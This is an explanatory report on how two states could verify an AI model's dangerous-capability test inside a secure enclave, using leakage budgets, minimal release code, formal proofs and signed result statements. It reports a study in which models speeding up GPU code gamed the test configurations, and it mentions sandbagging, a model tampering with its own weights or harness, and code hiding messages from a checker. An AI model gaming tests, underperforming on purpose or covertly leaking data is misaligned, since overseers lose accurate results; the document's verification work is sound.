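Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured such a distortion directly. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had to speed up programs for graphics processors. An automatic loop tested each new version in a few configurations, reported the results to the model and kept the version if it was faster. Gallego then tested the winning programs in a configuration that the loop had never used. Of the 53 programs that had become faster, 16 lost their advantage. In one task, one setting was 2 in every measured case. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for this value that made the program about eight times as fast, but with a value of 3 the program was slower than the original.

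Nobody had told the models to exploit the test. This matters for B because A's engineers might exploit it without meaning to, if they let an automated system improve the model and feed it the quarterly results. Gallego's models got much more feedback than A would, including the speed in every configuration, 10 to 15 times in a row. The rate of 30 per cent is also uncertain, since it comes from one type of chip and a single run for each task and model. Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the hardware was already working at its limit.

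### What B can learn by changing the questions

B, unlike A, knows the questions and wants to learn about the model. If B keeps the same 400 questions, it mainly sees how A is progressing. If it may replace them each quarter, it can ask about something new each time. The trick of repeating questions gives B eight answers from each exact score or two from each band, so eight rounds with new questions yield 64 answers from exact scores or 16 from bands.

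Sixteen bits are enough to do damage if B chooses its questions well. Suppose B knows that A trained its model on one of 65,536 classified documents. In each round, B could divide the remaining documents into four equal groups and find out which group contains the right one. After eight rounds, B would have identified the document using exactly the 16 bits that the band allows.

Replacing the questions makes most of what A has learned about the old ones useless, but B's knowledge of A's model remains useful for as long as A builds on the same data and methods. A and B therefore need separate counts of what each has learned, and replacing the questions can reset only A's count to zero.

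### Why noise is a poor fit

Statistical agencies often protect individuals by adding random noise to published figures. Differential privacy quantifies this protection. A method of release is ε-differentially private if replacing one question changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, each output is almost equally likely whichever question is used. The values of ε add up over several rounds, so eight rounds at ε = 1/8 have a total of 1. If the parties accept a small probability that the guarantee fails, the total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Hardt uses this rule to analyse a noisy version of the Ladder.

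On a test of 400 questions, one question can change the score by 0.25 points. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak. The scale of the distribution is the 0.25-point change divided by ε. For ε = 1/8 the scale is 0.25 / 0.125 = 2 points, so the noise stays within 6 points 95 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 18 per cent would land in band 3 or higher about one time in four, compared with one in six without the added noise.

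This loss of accuracy may be acceptable, but the noise protects only single questions. A's secrets need much more noise, because a single fact about the model can decide all 400 answers if B has written 400 versions of one question. The score could then move by 100 points, and the noise would need a scale of 800 points. Protecting against the majority attack also makes the result much less accurate. In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralized the attack. Scores in his code run from −1 to 1, so for 400 questions this is 7.5 percentage points. With that much noise, the model with a true rate of 18 per cent would land in the right band less than half the time.

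Noise also makes a signed result harder to check. If B doubts a score, the enclave can repeat the test on the stored model, but fresh noise would produce a different number, so nobody could tell whether the first was genuine. Each repetition also weakens the protection, because the average of many noisy scores approaches the true one. Finally, release code written to cheat could hide a message in noise that looks random.

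A and B could solve part of this by each submitting a secret random number before the run. The enclave would compute the noise from both numbers. Repeating the run would give the same result, and neither side could subtract the noise on its own. But both governments would still have to sign and publicly defend a figure they know is slightly wrong. Bands hide detail without making the result false, so they are probably the better choice here.

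### Keeping a leakage budget

A leakage budget is a fixed number of bits that the results may reveal before the parties stop or replace the questions. For A and B it could work like this:

1. **List the critical facts.** Each side checks that no permitted result can settle one of them.
2. **Put a price on every output.** The price is log₂ of the number of values it can take. "No result" counts as a value, and so do the quality digit, the outcome of a dispute and anything that only one side can see, such as the length of a run on the bill.
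3. **Keep one account for each observer.** One is for what A learns about the questions, one for what B learns about the model, and one for what the public learns about either.
4. **Deduct the price before the run starts.** A run that someone interrupts then costs as much as a complete one.
5. **Stop at zero.** The release code refuses any run that would exceed a budget.

Filtering each run separately can't replace this account. "Auditor in a box" can limit each run to one bit, but a hundred runs can still release a hundred bits.

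A and B should keep the count themselves, because the enclave loses its memory when it shuts down. If the enclave saved the count in an encrypted file, the operator could replace the file with an older copy, and the enclave would resume from an earlier round. A and B already have to approve every run, so each approval can state the round number, the hashes of the inputs and the bits left in each account. The enclave starts the run only if the two approvals match. Each approval should also name the key that this particular enclave created when it started. Otherwise the operator could reuse old approvals in a new enclave, and if the result contained fresh noise, every such run would reveal a little more.

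Gallego provides a formula that can tell B when to retire its questions. It assumes that the n questions are a random sample of those B could have written and that A knows nothing about them except the published results. If these results amount to k bits, then with probability 1 − β no score exceeds the model's true rate by more than:

r = √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2n))

The same formula holds for scores that are too low, which are B's main concern. A and B placed the first serious duty at 20 per cent because they consider a model dangerous at 30, so they have a margin of 10 points. With β = 0.05, the questions last for this many rounds before r exceeds the margin:

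| Result in each round | 400 questions | 1,600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, fail or "no result" | 3 | 25 |
| Four bands or "no result" | 2 | 17 |
| Band and quality digit | 1 | 12 |
| Score rounded to 5 points or "no result" | 1 | 9 |
| Exact score or "no result" | 0 | 4 |

About 1,060 questions would be enough for all eight rounds with a band and a quality digit. With only 400, the margin would have to be about 16 points. B might reasonably accept that larger margin, because the formula covers the worst-case developer and the majority attack shifts an exact score by only about 4 points in the same time. If A may know the questions from elsewhere, for instance because they have leaked into training data, B should not rely on the formula and has to retire the questions at once. The formula also doesn't detect a model that fails dangerous questions on purpose, because it would do just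 as badly on any other sample.

B can add a direct check by using two sets of questions, as the ARC Prize does with its puzzles. B would submit 800 questions at the start, and the enclave would randomly reserve half of them for the last round. If A has tuned its model to the quarterly results, the model should score differently on the 400 reserved questions than on the other 400. The difference between two scores near 20 per cent has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a gap of more than 6 points would be hard to explain by chance. The release code should report only whether the gap exceeded 6 points, which reveals one more bit.

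## Building release code that both sides can check

The schema and the leakage budget only work if a program inside the enclave enforces them. State A and State B both have to trust this program, and neither will rely on the other's assurances. They would struggle to check all the software in the enclave, because the code that runs and scores a model is long and State A may want to redact parts of it. The usual solution is to prevent that code from sending anything out of the enclave, and to release output only through a second program that is short enough for both sides to read line by line.

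### A short program with the only exit

Brahmakshatriya, Garg and colleagues (2019) tried this in *CONFLLVM* with an image classifier in an Intel enclave, where both the pictures and the model were secret. They treated the neural network and the library that runs it, about 36,000 lines of code, as untrusted. The trusted part contained only general-purpose code, such as Intel's enclave toolkit, and a function called a declassifier, which sends the name of the picture's category to the computer outside the enclave. A special compiler added checks to the untrusted code so that private data could leave only through the declassifier. The checks made the classifier about 27 per cent slower.

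A and B can divide their software in the same way. The evaluation code consists of A's code for running the model and B's code for scoring the answers, and it has no network connection, disk or log file. When it finishes, it writes the number of correct answers and the quality digit to an agreed place in memory. The release program reads these two numbers, turns them into the three-digit result and shuts the enclave down.

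Suppose A's hidden code reads all of B's questions and is written to leak them. It can influence only which of the nine permitted results appears, so it can leak at most 3.17 bits, which the budget already counts. As long as the separation holds, B can be sure of this limit without reading A's code. Both sides still have to read the scoring code, because the separation doesn't prevent a miscount from producing a well-formed but false result. For the parts that A blacks out, B has to rely on the control questions.

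The separation can fail if both programs share the same memory. Brahmakshatriya and colleagues illustrate this with a web server that checks a user's password before sending a file. The server has three bugs:

- It writes the password to a log file by mistake.
- It can copy more bytes than the file contains, and the password is stored right after the file.
- It passes a text template to a printing function, which prints other parts of the memory if the template has too many placeholders.

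The compiler catches the first bug because the programmer has marked the password as private and the log as public. To stop the other two, it places private and public data in separate regions of memory, and the program checks at each access that the address is in the right region. A copy that runs too far then reads only public data. Checks on jumps prevent an attacker from skipping the memory checks or entering the trusted part halfway through.

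The compiler accepts only C programs, but much of the software for large language models is written in other languages and runs on GPUs. It also has only two labels, private and public, so it can't keep A's secrets apart from B's inside the enclave. A and B could instead run the release program in a separate enclave, connected to the first by a link that carries only the two numbers. That would probably be easier to check than thousands of inserted tests, but A and B would have to attest both enclaves.

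### The release program in pseudocode

For the running example, the release program could look like this:

```
POLICY = hash of the agreed release policy
PRICE  = 3.17 bits            # log2 of the 9 permitted results

# Before the enclave can decrypt anything
a = approval signed by A
b = approval signed by B
if either signature is invalid:            refuse
if a and b differ in any field:            refuse
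if a.policy is not POLICY:                 refuse
if a.enclave_key is not this enclave's:    refuse
if a.round is not a whole number 1 to 8:   refuse
if any account in a.bits_left < PRICE:     refuse

# From here on, only three digits can leave
decrypt the model, the questions and the evaluation code
ok = their hashes match a.inputs
if ok: start the evaluation code
wait until the fixed hour, then stop the evaluation code

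correct, quality = the two numbers in the agreed place
if ok, and correct is a whole number from 0 to 400,
   and quality is 1 or 2:
    if correct < 40:        band = 1
    else if correct < 80:   band = 2
    else if correct < 160:  band = 3
    else:                   band = 4
else:
    band = 0, quality = 0

print a.round, band, quality
erase all keys and shut down
```

The checks in the first half depend only on the approvals, which contain no secrets. The program can therefore openly report why it refused, and the parties can correct a wrong round number within minutes. Once the enclave has decrypted the secrets, every path through the program outputs three digits at the same hour, and a failure is indistinguishable from any other 00.

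The approvals state the balance of each leakage account, and the program refuses to proceed if A's and B's balances differ. The program includes the policy's hash, so nobody can run it under an older policy whose schema permits more disclosure.

The program prints only values on a short list, so hidden code cannot leak part of a test question through the last digits of a score. It also prints only once. Brahmakshatriya and colleagues warn that a trusted function, such as a password checker, can be harmless when untrusted code calls it once but leak a secret when called many times.

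A real version would be longer. It would need a library for signatures, hashes and decryption, which would probably contain far more code than the release program. A and B should therefore choose an existing library that outside experts have examined.

### From source code to measurement

Reading the source code only helps if the enclave runs a program compiled from exactly that code, and nobody can tell that from the hash in an attestation. A reproducible build closes this gap, because anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same file. A and B would proceed as follows:

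1. They agree on the final source code, and each keeps a copy and its hash.
2. They agree on the build environment, meaning the exact versions of the compiler, the libraries and the operating system, and all the settings.
3. Each side compiles the program on its own computer, disconnected from any network.
4. Each calculates the measurement that an enclave with this software should report. The measurement also covers the enclave's operating system, so they have to build that too.
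5. They compare their measurements. If these differ, they look for the cause, correct it and build again.
6. Before each round, each side requests an attestation and compares the reported measurement with the one it calculated itself.

Step 5 usually takes several attempts. Many compilers write the date, the name of a folder or a random identifier into the finished file, and some include files in whatever order the disk returns them. Private signing keys caused the same problem in Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot, where outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's measurement. Building the software without a signature and storing the signature in a separate file solves this.

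B can't compile the parts of the evaluation code that A blacks out, so the pseudocode loads the evaluation code as an input, like the model and the questions. The measurement then covers only software that both sides have read and built, and the approvals identify the hidden code by its hash. B can use the hash to check that the code hasn't changed since the previous round, without knowing what the code does.

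A reproducible build does not reveal a back door added by the compiler, because A and B both get the same file with the same back door, and their measurements match. To check the compiler, A and B can compile its source code with a second, unrelated compiler and use the result to check the first. They can also examine the finished program. Brahmakshatriya and colleagues wrote a separate verifier that reads compiled code and rejects it if any of the required checks are missing. The verifier has 1,500 lines, not counting the standard tool it uses to decode machine instructions, while the compiler has about 5 million. It also found bugs in the compiler during development.

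### What a proof would state

Reading and testing can both miss a rare case, and a mathematical proof covers every case. Write s for the two numbers that the evaluation code leaves behind, p(s) for the band and quality digit that the policy assigns to them, a for the approvals, and out(a, s) for what the release program prints. The proof would have to establish:

for all a, s and s′: if p(s) = p(s′), then out(a, s) = out(a, s′)

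This is delimited release, applied to the release program alone. For example, two runs of normal quality in round 5 might have 85 and 150 correct answers. Both belong in band 3, so the program has to print 531 for each. If a programmer had left in a line that also prints the count, the outputs would differ and the proof would fail.

The release program is small enough that A and B could also test every valid case. There are 401 possible counts, two possible quality digits and eight rounds, which makes 6,416 cases, and a computer can run them all in seconds. But this test wouldn't find code that behaves differently on a certain date, which a proof would rule out. A second proof has to show that the evaluation code can't release information any other way.

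The proof has to show that the printed expression equals the permitted one in every state the program can reach, because a check that compares their values during a run can pass by coincidence. *VERONICA* (Schoepe, Murray and Sabelfeld, 2020) gives the example of a program that may publish the average of its last five inputs. If the average is 42 and the program instead publishes a different secret that also happens to be 42, the output looks correct but reveals the wrong secret. Similarly, release code that printed the chemistry band instead of the overall band would pass such a check in every quarter in which the two bands agree.

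In *Assume but Verify*, Murray, Ernst and colleagues (2023) have the programmer mark each line at which the program deliberately reveals something. Checking the program then takes two steps, a proof that it reveals nothing except at these lines and an audit that compares each marked line with the written policy. In their introductory example, a program may publish the average of a set of secret numbers once it has received at least six. The proof shows that nothing else leaks, and the audit shows that the program has received at least six numbers whenever it reaches the marked line and that the value it publishes is their average.

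This division would suit two governments because programmers can work on the proof while negotiators are still discussing the policy, and lawyers can follow the audit without understanding memory addresses. If the parties later change a threshold, they may have to repeat little more than the audit.

### What researchers have proved so far

Several projects have verified enclave software or complete systems. Ironclad Apps (2014), from Microsoft Research, proved properties of an entire software stack, including a small operating-system kernel, a cryptographic library and four applications, down to the machine instructions. Moat (2015) checks the machine code of programs for Intel enclaves and proves that they don't leak data marked as secret, even if an attacker controls the operating system. Komodo (2017) replaces much of the enclave hardware with a small verified program. Its proof shows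 that the operating system and other enclaves cannot read or change an enclave's contents.

Brahmakshatriya and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of machine code, that code which passes the verifier's checks leaks no private data, provided that the trusted functions it calls don't leak any. Programmers don't have to write a new proof for each application. The method works on large programs. For the web server NGINX, they compiled about 124,000 lines with the checks, changed or added 160 lines and put another 138 in the trusted part. The directory server OpenLDAP, with 300,000 lines, needed about 150 new or edited lines. The researchers also planted three security holes in test programs, and the checks stopped all three leaks. The condition about trusted functions matters most for A and B, because their release program is the trusted part and they would have to prove its correctness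 separately.

VERONICA is a method for proving that multithreaded programs don't leak secrets, and it can handle permissions that depend on events. In one example, a program shows a user a secret text and asks whether it may copy the text to a less protected area. Schoepe and colleagues show how to prove that the program copies only the text the user has just seen, and only after the user answers "yes". A and B approve before the run instead, but they could use the same method to prove that their release code outputs nothing until it has received both approvals. The verified examples are short, with up to five threads of a few lines each.

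Verdeca, a tool that Murray and colleagues built for programs in a subset of C, made it possible to verify larger programs. Their case studies are about ten times as large as the averaging program, which they consider typical of what researchers could verify before. One is a server for sealed-bid auctions that keeps the highest bid secret until the auction closes. Another is a location service that adds noise to its answers and has a fixed privacy budget, which the proof shows it never exceeds. A and B need a very similar proof for their leakage accounts. This should be feasible, since the release program is much simpler than an auction server with many clients.

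*KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026) uses the processor to control what data leaves an enclave. The developer marks the secret data, and the processor stores an extra bit with each 64-bit block to record the mark. Any value that the program computes from marked data is marked too. The developer also lists the routes through the program that may end in a release and stores a hash of each. The processor hashes every branch and jump the program takes. If the program tries to write marked data outside the enclave, the processor compares this hash with the stored hashes and writes zeros if none match.

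The modified processor is about 6 per cent slower and needs about 11 per cent more circuitry. In one test, the researchers added a memory bug to a program that monitors electrical transformers, and the processor blocked the resulting leak. The design has been tested mainly against known attacks, which is weaker evidence than a proof. The processor also checks the route but not the value, so a mistake on a permitted route would get through. Because the hash covers everything from the start of the enclave, the developer would also have to list every route through the evaluation code. KingsGuard would therefore suit A and B only if the release program ran in its own enclave. It currently exists on a small experimental processor and in a simulator, not on the GPUs that a large model needs.

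### What a proof leaves out

A proof can show that a program follows its policy, but the policy may be bad. If B submits 400 rewordings of one question, even a verified program will publish the answer to that question. The definition of security may also be too weak. Schoepe and colleagues describe a program that is allowed to publish a person's day and month of birth but not the year. It publishes the day if the person was born after 2000 and the month otherwise. Their basic definition accepts this program, although anyone who sees which of the two appears learns whether the person was born after 2000. The definition gives the stronger guarantee of delimited release only for programs that do not branch on secrets they are forbidden to publish.

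Timing is often missing too. Brahmakshatriya and colleagues exclude it, and so do Allaqband and colleagues, although they show that their design works with an existing defence against one type of timing attack. Murray and colleagues assume an attacker who can see how long the program runs, which branches it takes and which memory addresses it uses. The release program could probably meet this strict standard if the programmers rewrote its branches. A language model normally can't, because a long answer takes longer than a short one. Even if every run lasts until the fixed hour, the machine's operator could measure its power consumption during the run.

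Proofs about source code assume that the compiler translates it faithfully, and some also simplify the arithmetic. Verdeca, for example, treats whole numbers as if they could grow without limit, so programmers have to rule out overflow separately. Overflow in the release program could put a model in the wrong band. A counter that can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255 would store 300 correct answers as 44, and a model that belongs in band 4 would appear in band 2.

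A proof about software usually assumes that the firmware and chip running the compiled program work correctly. Researchers have repeatedly published weaknesses in commercial enclave hardware that expose secrets. If A and B have a proof of the release program, they can therefore worry less about that program and should spend the time they save on the firmware and chip.

### A language model as the last check

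Fixed code works well for a result with nine possible values but is much less useful for a paragraph of text, because no formula can list every sentence that gives away a secret. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, tested whether a language model can do the checking. In one of their three tasks, one party submits a confidential document to an enclave, and others ask questions about it. The questioners should get useful answers without learning certain names, places and dates.

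The enclave has two defences. The model that answers has gone through extra training to resist questions designed to extract the secrets. A second model, Qwen3-8B, then reads each answer and rewrites it if it finds a secret. Duddu and He attacked the system with questions that they had optimized to make it leak. The table shows the share of answers that revealed a secret, either word for word or in a paraphrase:

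| Answering model | No defence | After training | After training and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 21% | 2% |

With the training and the checker combined, the average leak rate was between 0 and 5 per cent across all three tasks and every type of question. The training alone was less reliable. When the attackers asked gemma-2-9b to describe or spell out secrets from a database, the training raised the leak rate from 67 to 89 per cent, and adding the checker lowered it to 5 per cent.

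The true rates are probably higher. Duddu and He used an automatic tool to find the names, places and dates in each document. If the tool missed one, the model was not trained to protect it, the checker did not look for it, and its disclosure was not counted as a leak. They point out that their figures are a lower bound. Qwen3-8B also served as the judge that counted paraphrased leaks, so the judge is likely to miss a paraphrase that the checker missed.

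For A and B, even the reported rates would be too high. Suppose the enclave added a short written comment to each quarterly result, and each comment had a 3 per cent chance of revealing a secret. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one leak in eight rounds is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 per cent. Malicious evaluation code could leak secrets more reliably by hiding a message in its choice of words. The checker releases unchanged any answer that looks harmless, so the message would probably get through.

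| | Fixed code | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable results | A short list of values | Free text |
| Limit on leakage | 3.17 bits per round, by counting | No firm limit, only measured rates |
| Proof that it follows the policy | Possible | Not with current methods |
| Extra time per result | Negligible | 8.6 seconds to check, 29.4 more to rewrite |

A language model would be more useful to A and B before the exit. It could judge whether an answer to an open question is correct, or look for rewordings among B's 400 questions. Its mistakes would make the score less accurate, but the release program would still print one of nine results. If a model scores the answers, A and B should adopt two details from the experiment. The checker assumes a leak when it can't interpret the model's verdict, so an unclear verdict doesn't let anything through. The answering model generates the same number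 of words or word fragments each time, padding short answers, so an answer's length doesn't affect the running time.

### Certification and authentication

Engineers who build devices for warhead inspections have to satisfy both the host, which owns the warhead, and the inspector. The host has to certify the device by confirming that it is safe and cannot reveal secrets. The inspector has to authenticate it by confirming that it is genuine and gives true results. Giving one party access to the device can undo the other's check. Once the host has certified the device, it won't want the inspector to handle it again, because the inspector could add a transmitter. The inspector won't want to leave it alone with the host, which could add the kind of hidden switch that Tolk described.

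One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. A host that tampers with one risks discovery. Software is easier to check because A and B can each keep a copy of the release program and examine it for as long as they like. The attestation then shows that the enclave runs the same program.

In an AI evaluation, both states need to perform both tasks. A has to certify that the program won't reveal its model, and B has to certify that it won't reveal the questions. B also has to authenticate the score, because A could gain from a false low one. A has to authenticate it too, because a false high score could trigger duties for a harmless model.

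Features that help with certification often hinder authentication, and vice versa. A detailed log would help B authenticate the score, but A would have to certify every line of it. If A scrambled its code to protect trade secrets, B could no longer read it. A program that does less is easier to certify and authenticate because it has fewer ways to leak and fewer places to hide a switch. A and B could write a maximum length for the release program into the policy, so that later additions have to replace something.

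They should also write the program together, as the United Kingdom and Norway did when they designed their information barrier. If A wrote it alone, B's experts would have to search its code for tricks, which is much harder than understanding code they helped write. Alternatively, each state could write its own version, and the enclave would print a result only if the two agreed. That would catch honest mistakes, but either side could then produce a 00 whenever it disliked the score, and both would have twice as much code to check.

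The computer is still a physical object, so A and B need to select it at random, as the inspectors do. They could buy ten identical servers from ordinary commercial stock, take several apart and choose one of the others at random for the evaluation. This would probably reveal tampering if someone had altered many of the machines. It would not reveal a flaw that the manufacturer had built into every chip of that type, unless the experts who took the servers apart could recognize it.

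## Writing the result statement that will be signed

At the end of round 5, the release program prints 531. Anyone could type these digits, and State C can't tell from them which model took the test, which questions it answered or where the cut-offs were. State A and State B therefore sign a result statement, a machine-readable record that contains the result and identifies the model, test, code and policy used to produce it.

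### The fields and what each one prevents

Each field stops anyone from attaching genuine evidence to the wrong thing. The fields for the evaluation code, the model and the test contain commitments, which are published values that fix a secret without revealing it.

| Field | Contents | What someone could substitute without it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The three digits | A different band |
| Policy | Hash of the published release policy | Other cut-offs, such as 10, 30 and 60 per cent, under which a score of 55 would also be band 3 |
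| Release code | Measurement of the enclave's software | A program that always prints band 1 |
| Evaluation code | Commitment to the code that runs and scores the model | Code that cuts off the same model's reasoning after a few words |
| Model | Commitment to the weights | A weaker model |
| Test | Commitment to the 400 questions | Questions that no model can answer |
| Run number | A count of all runs, including failed ones | The more convenient of two runs in the same round |
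| Random value | A number that C publishes just before the run | A rehearsal from months earlier |
| Time | The scheduled hour of publication | A late run, after A has had time to prepare another model |
| Previous statement | Hash of the last signed statement | A new version of an old result |
| Evidence | Hash of the attestation and its certificates | A result that no enclave produced |

The measurement can't replace the three commitments. According to *Double Blind Evals*, if a model tried to change its own weights, test harness or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. This check can only work for files the hash covers. In A and B's enclave, the model, the questions and the evaluation code are inputs that the hash doesn't cover, so each needs its own field.

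The random value and the timestamp set the earliest and latest times the run could have taken place. An attestation that contains C's random value can't be older than that value. To show that the attestation isn't newer than they claim, A and B can send its hash to a timestamping authority, a service that adds the current time and signs the hash and time together. The enclave's own clock would be weaker evidence, because the machine's operator may be able to change it.

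### The statement for round 5

With hashes shortened to eight characters, the full statement could look like this:

```
format            result-statement-1
run               6
result            531
policy            4f1c09be
release code      a83d5572
evaluation code   17e0c4d9
model             c25b8e13
test              90fa36d7
random value      5be2710c
time              2028-03-31T12:00:00Z
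previous          6d72ab40
evidence          e1947c2f
```

The run number is 6 because the first attempt at round 2 failed.

The hardware lets a program add its own data to an attestation, so the release program needs one step that is not in the pseudocode. Before it erases its keys, it hashes every line above "evidence" and requests an attestation that contains this hash. A and B then add the last line themselves. The program should request only one attestation, because if the hardware's signatures include a random element, malicious code could request thousands and release the one whose characters happen to encode part of a question.

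Before the run starts, A and B know everything above the last line except two digits of the result. They can compare their copies in advance, and only nine versions are possible. Apart from technical details about the chip, the long statement therefore reveals no more than the three digits do.

### Why a plain hash is not enough

To commit to a secret m, its owner chooses a long random number r and publishes:

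c = H(r ‖ m)

H is a hash function, and ‖ means that one value follows the other. To open the commitment, the owner reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out m from c, and binding, meaning that the owner can't later open c to a different m (Perry and Zhukov, 2025, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*). The random number r should have a fixed length. Otherwise the owner could later move the boundary between r and m and claim to have committed to a shorter text.

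A plain hash H(m) is also binding, but it hides m only if nobody can guess m. Suppose B published a plain hash of each question, and A suspected that one question was about a property of some compound. With 50,000 compounds and 100 likely wordings, A would have 5 million candidates. A laptop could hash them all in seconds, and a match would give A the exact question. If B hashes each question together with a random 256-bit number, A would have to guess that number too, which is practically impossible.

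A plain hash of the model weights would leak information, even though nobody could guess a whole set of weights. Anyone could hash every public model and check whether A had submitted one of them. A thief trying to sell a stolen file could use the hash to prove that the file was A's model.

The choice of random number also determines what C can learn by comparing rounds. B should use the same number in all eight rounds, so that an unchanged commitment shows that the questions are unchanged. If A also reuses its number, everyone can see in which quarters it updated its model, so A may prefer a new number each time. If A does reuse its number, "the model has changed" belongs on the list of permitted outputs and should be counted against the leakage budget.

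The enclave has to check the commitments, so A and B upload their random numbers along with their files. They also have to keep these numbers safe, because a party can't open its own commitment in a dispute without its number.

### Opening part of a commitment later

Perry and Zhukov propose a treaty between the United States and Russia that would track individual warheads. Each warhead would have a "passport", and each event, such as a repair or transport, would add a record with 11 fields, including the location, the operation and the commitment to the previous record.

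The owner adds a separate random value to each field and hashes the two together. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash, its root, is the commitment to the whole record. The other country receives only the root and a mathematical proof that the event follows the treaty's rules. At agreed intervals, it can pick a record and ask for particular fields. The owner reveals these with the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root, and the other fields stay secret.

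An opening can reveal more than the fields it covers. In one example, Russia asks about a record and learns that it concerns maintenance in Texas. The answer includes the link to the previous record, so Russia also learns that both records belong to the same warhead. Russia can then use the treaty's rules to work out the warhead's location and status at the time of the earlier record.

Perry and Zhukov's prototype took 0.16 seconds to make a 79-byte commitment. The proof of compliance took about 37 minutes to produce and 0.02 seconds to check. A country recording 10,000 events a day for 30 years would have to store about 22 gigabytes. The method can't verify that the owner recorded the truth, but Perry and Zhukov expect the records to be accurate because each country needs them to keep track of its own weapons.

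The two countries don't trust each other's hash functions, so Perry and Zhukov use both an American and a Russian one and write the two results one after the other. A cheat would have to break both functions to swap a record unnoticed. The second function doesn't add secrecy, though, because an attacker who could recover the input from either hash would have the secret.

A and B can include the hash of the previous statement in each new one and publish every statement in a log. If they later changed the round 3 statement, it would no longer match the hash in the round 4 statement. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite and re-sign every later statement, and anyone with an old copy could still expose them. The log makes old copies easy to find.

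B can also commit to its test with a Merkle tree of 400 questions. To open one question, B reveals the question, its random value and nine hashes. After the last round, C could choose 20 questions at random and ask B to open them. If a tenth of the questions were nonsense, C would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. But many questions about weapons would be too dangerous to open even then, and if B can choose which ones to withhold, it can withhold the bad ones.

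A could commit to its model before the test. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers lodge a commitment to every checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) with at least one independent body. C could then ask for proof that the model A submitted was one of these checkpoints. Without these earlier commitments, C sees only the one A made for the test.

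### "Attestable Audits" and its missing result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al.) is the closest existing design to this statement and describes three protocols. The first prepares a compressed model, because some enclaves are too small for the original. The developer checks the enclave's attestation and sends the encrypted model. The enclave compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, then hashes the original and compressed versions. It returns the compressed model and publishes an attestation containing both hashes. Without that attestation, a developer could test an unrelated small model and call it a compressed version.

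In the second protocol, the developer uploads the compressed model and the auditor uploads the test and its code. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, which keeps them from interfering with the rest of the software, and produces a single aggregate result. In the third protocol, a user sends the model a prompt and receives an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. A's secret model has no such users, so C can't check it that way.

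Schnabl and colleagues write that their audit's attestation binds the result to the hashes of the model and the test. In their pseudocode, however, the attestation contains only the two hashes, and the enclave publishes the result separately. If a program followed the pseudocode exactly, someone could put a different score next to a genuine attestation. This may be a slip, but it shows how easily a designer can forget the result, which is the most important field. The design also uses plain hashes, and they deliberately leave out protection against replaying old messages. A single hash covers both the test and its code, so an outsider couldn't tell which of them had changed.

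They tested a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat tests whether a model gives toxic replies. The first three columns show the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the last shows it at 16 bits on a GPU:

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
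|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The paper's headline figure, that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU.

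Chance alone moves a score on 500 questions by about 2 points, so the differences in accuracy between the first three columns are probably noise. The 7.5-point gap to the GPU is less likely to be noise. Part of it seems to come from answers that the scoring code couldn't parse, since the enclave's accuracy rises to 57.4 per cent when they are excluded. The text also gives 54.6 per cent for the uncompressed model, which would make the gap only about 3 points. Either gap could put a model in a lower band, so if A tests a compressed version, the statement should have a separate field for the original.

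A and B may not need to compress anything. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports newer measurements by the think tank Pour Demain, which ran a model of about 744 billion parameters on eight GPUs with enclave protection. The protection increased running time by 5 to 7 per cent in ordinary use, and by about a third when software also recorded the model's internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves, so it has an interest in low figures.

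*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a more complete record. The enclave signs a bundle containing the output and its hash, the measurement, the attestation, a timestamp and three hashes of the input. The input hashes cover the applicant's original file, a version without hidden text, and everything the model finally read. An auditor can therefore tell at which stage someone altered a proposal.

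The agency also publishes the approved hashes in a signed list before it evaluates anything, so it can't redefine the correct setup afterwards. A and B should do the same with the policy and the expected measurement before round 1. According to the design proposal, the agency could have a conflict of interest if it maintains this list itself, so it may be better to leave the list to an independent body. Nobody has built or measured the system. Only the enclave signs the bundle, so the signature doesn't show that two opposing parties accepted the setup.

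### Identical bytes and existing formats

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, and the same information can be encoded in many ways. If A's software writes the run number before the result and B's writes it after, the two states sign different messages. Each signature is valid only for its own state's version, so neither version has two valid signatures.

Ambiguous files are worse, because both governments could sign one and honestly disagree about what they had signed. For example, if a file contains the field "result" twice, with 531 first and 511 later, some programs read the first value and others the last. The policy should therefore fix the order of the fields, the spacing and the format of every value, and forbid repeated or unknown fields. The release program should write the lines once, and A and B should sign an exact copy, byte for byte.

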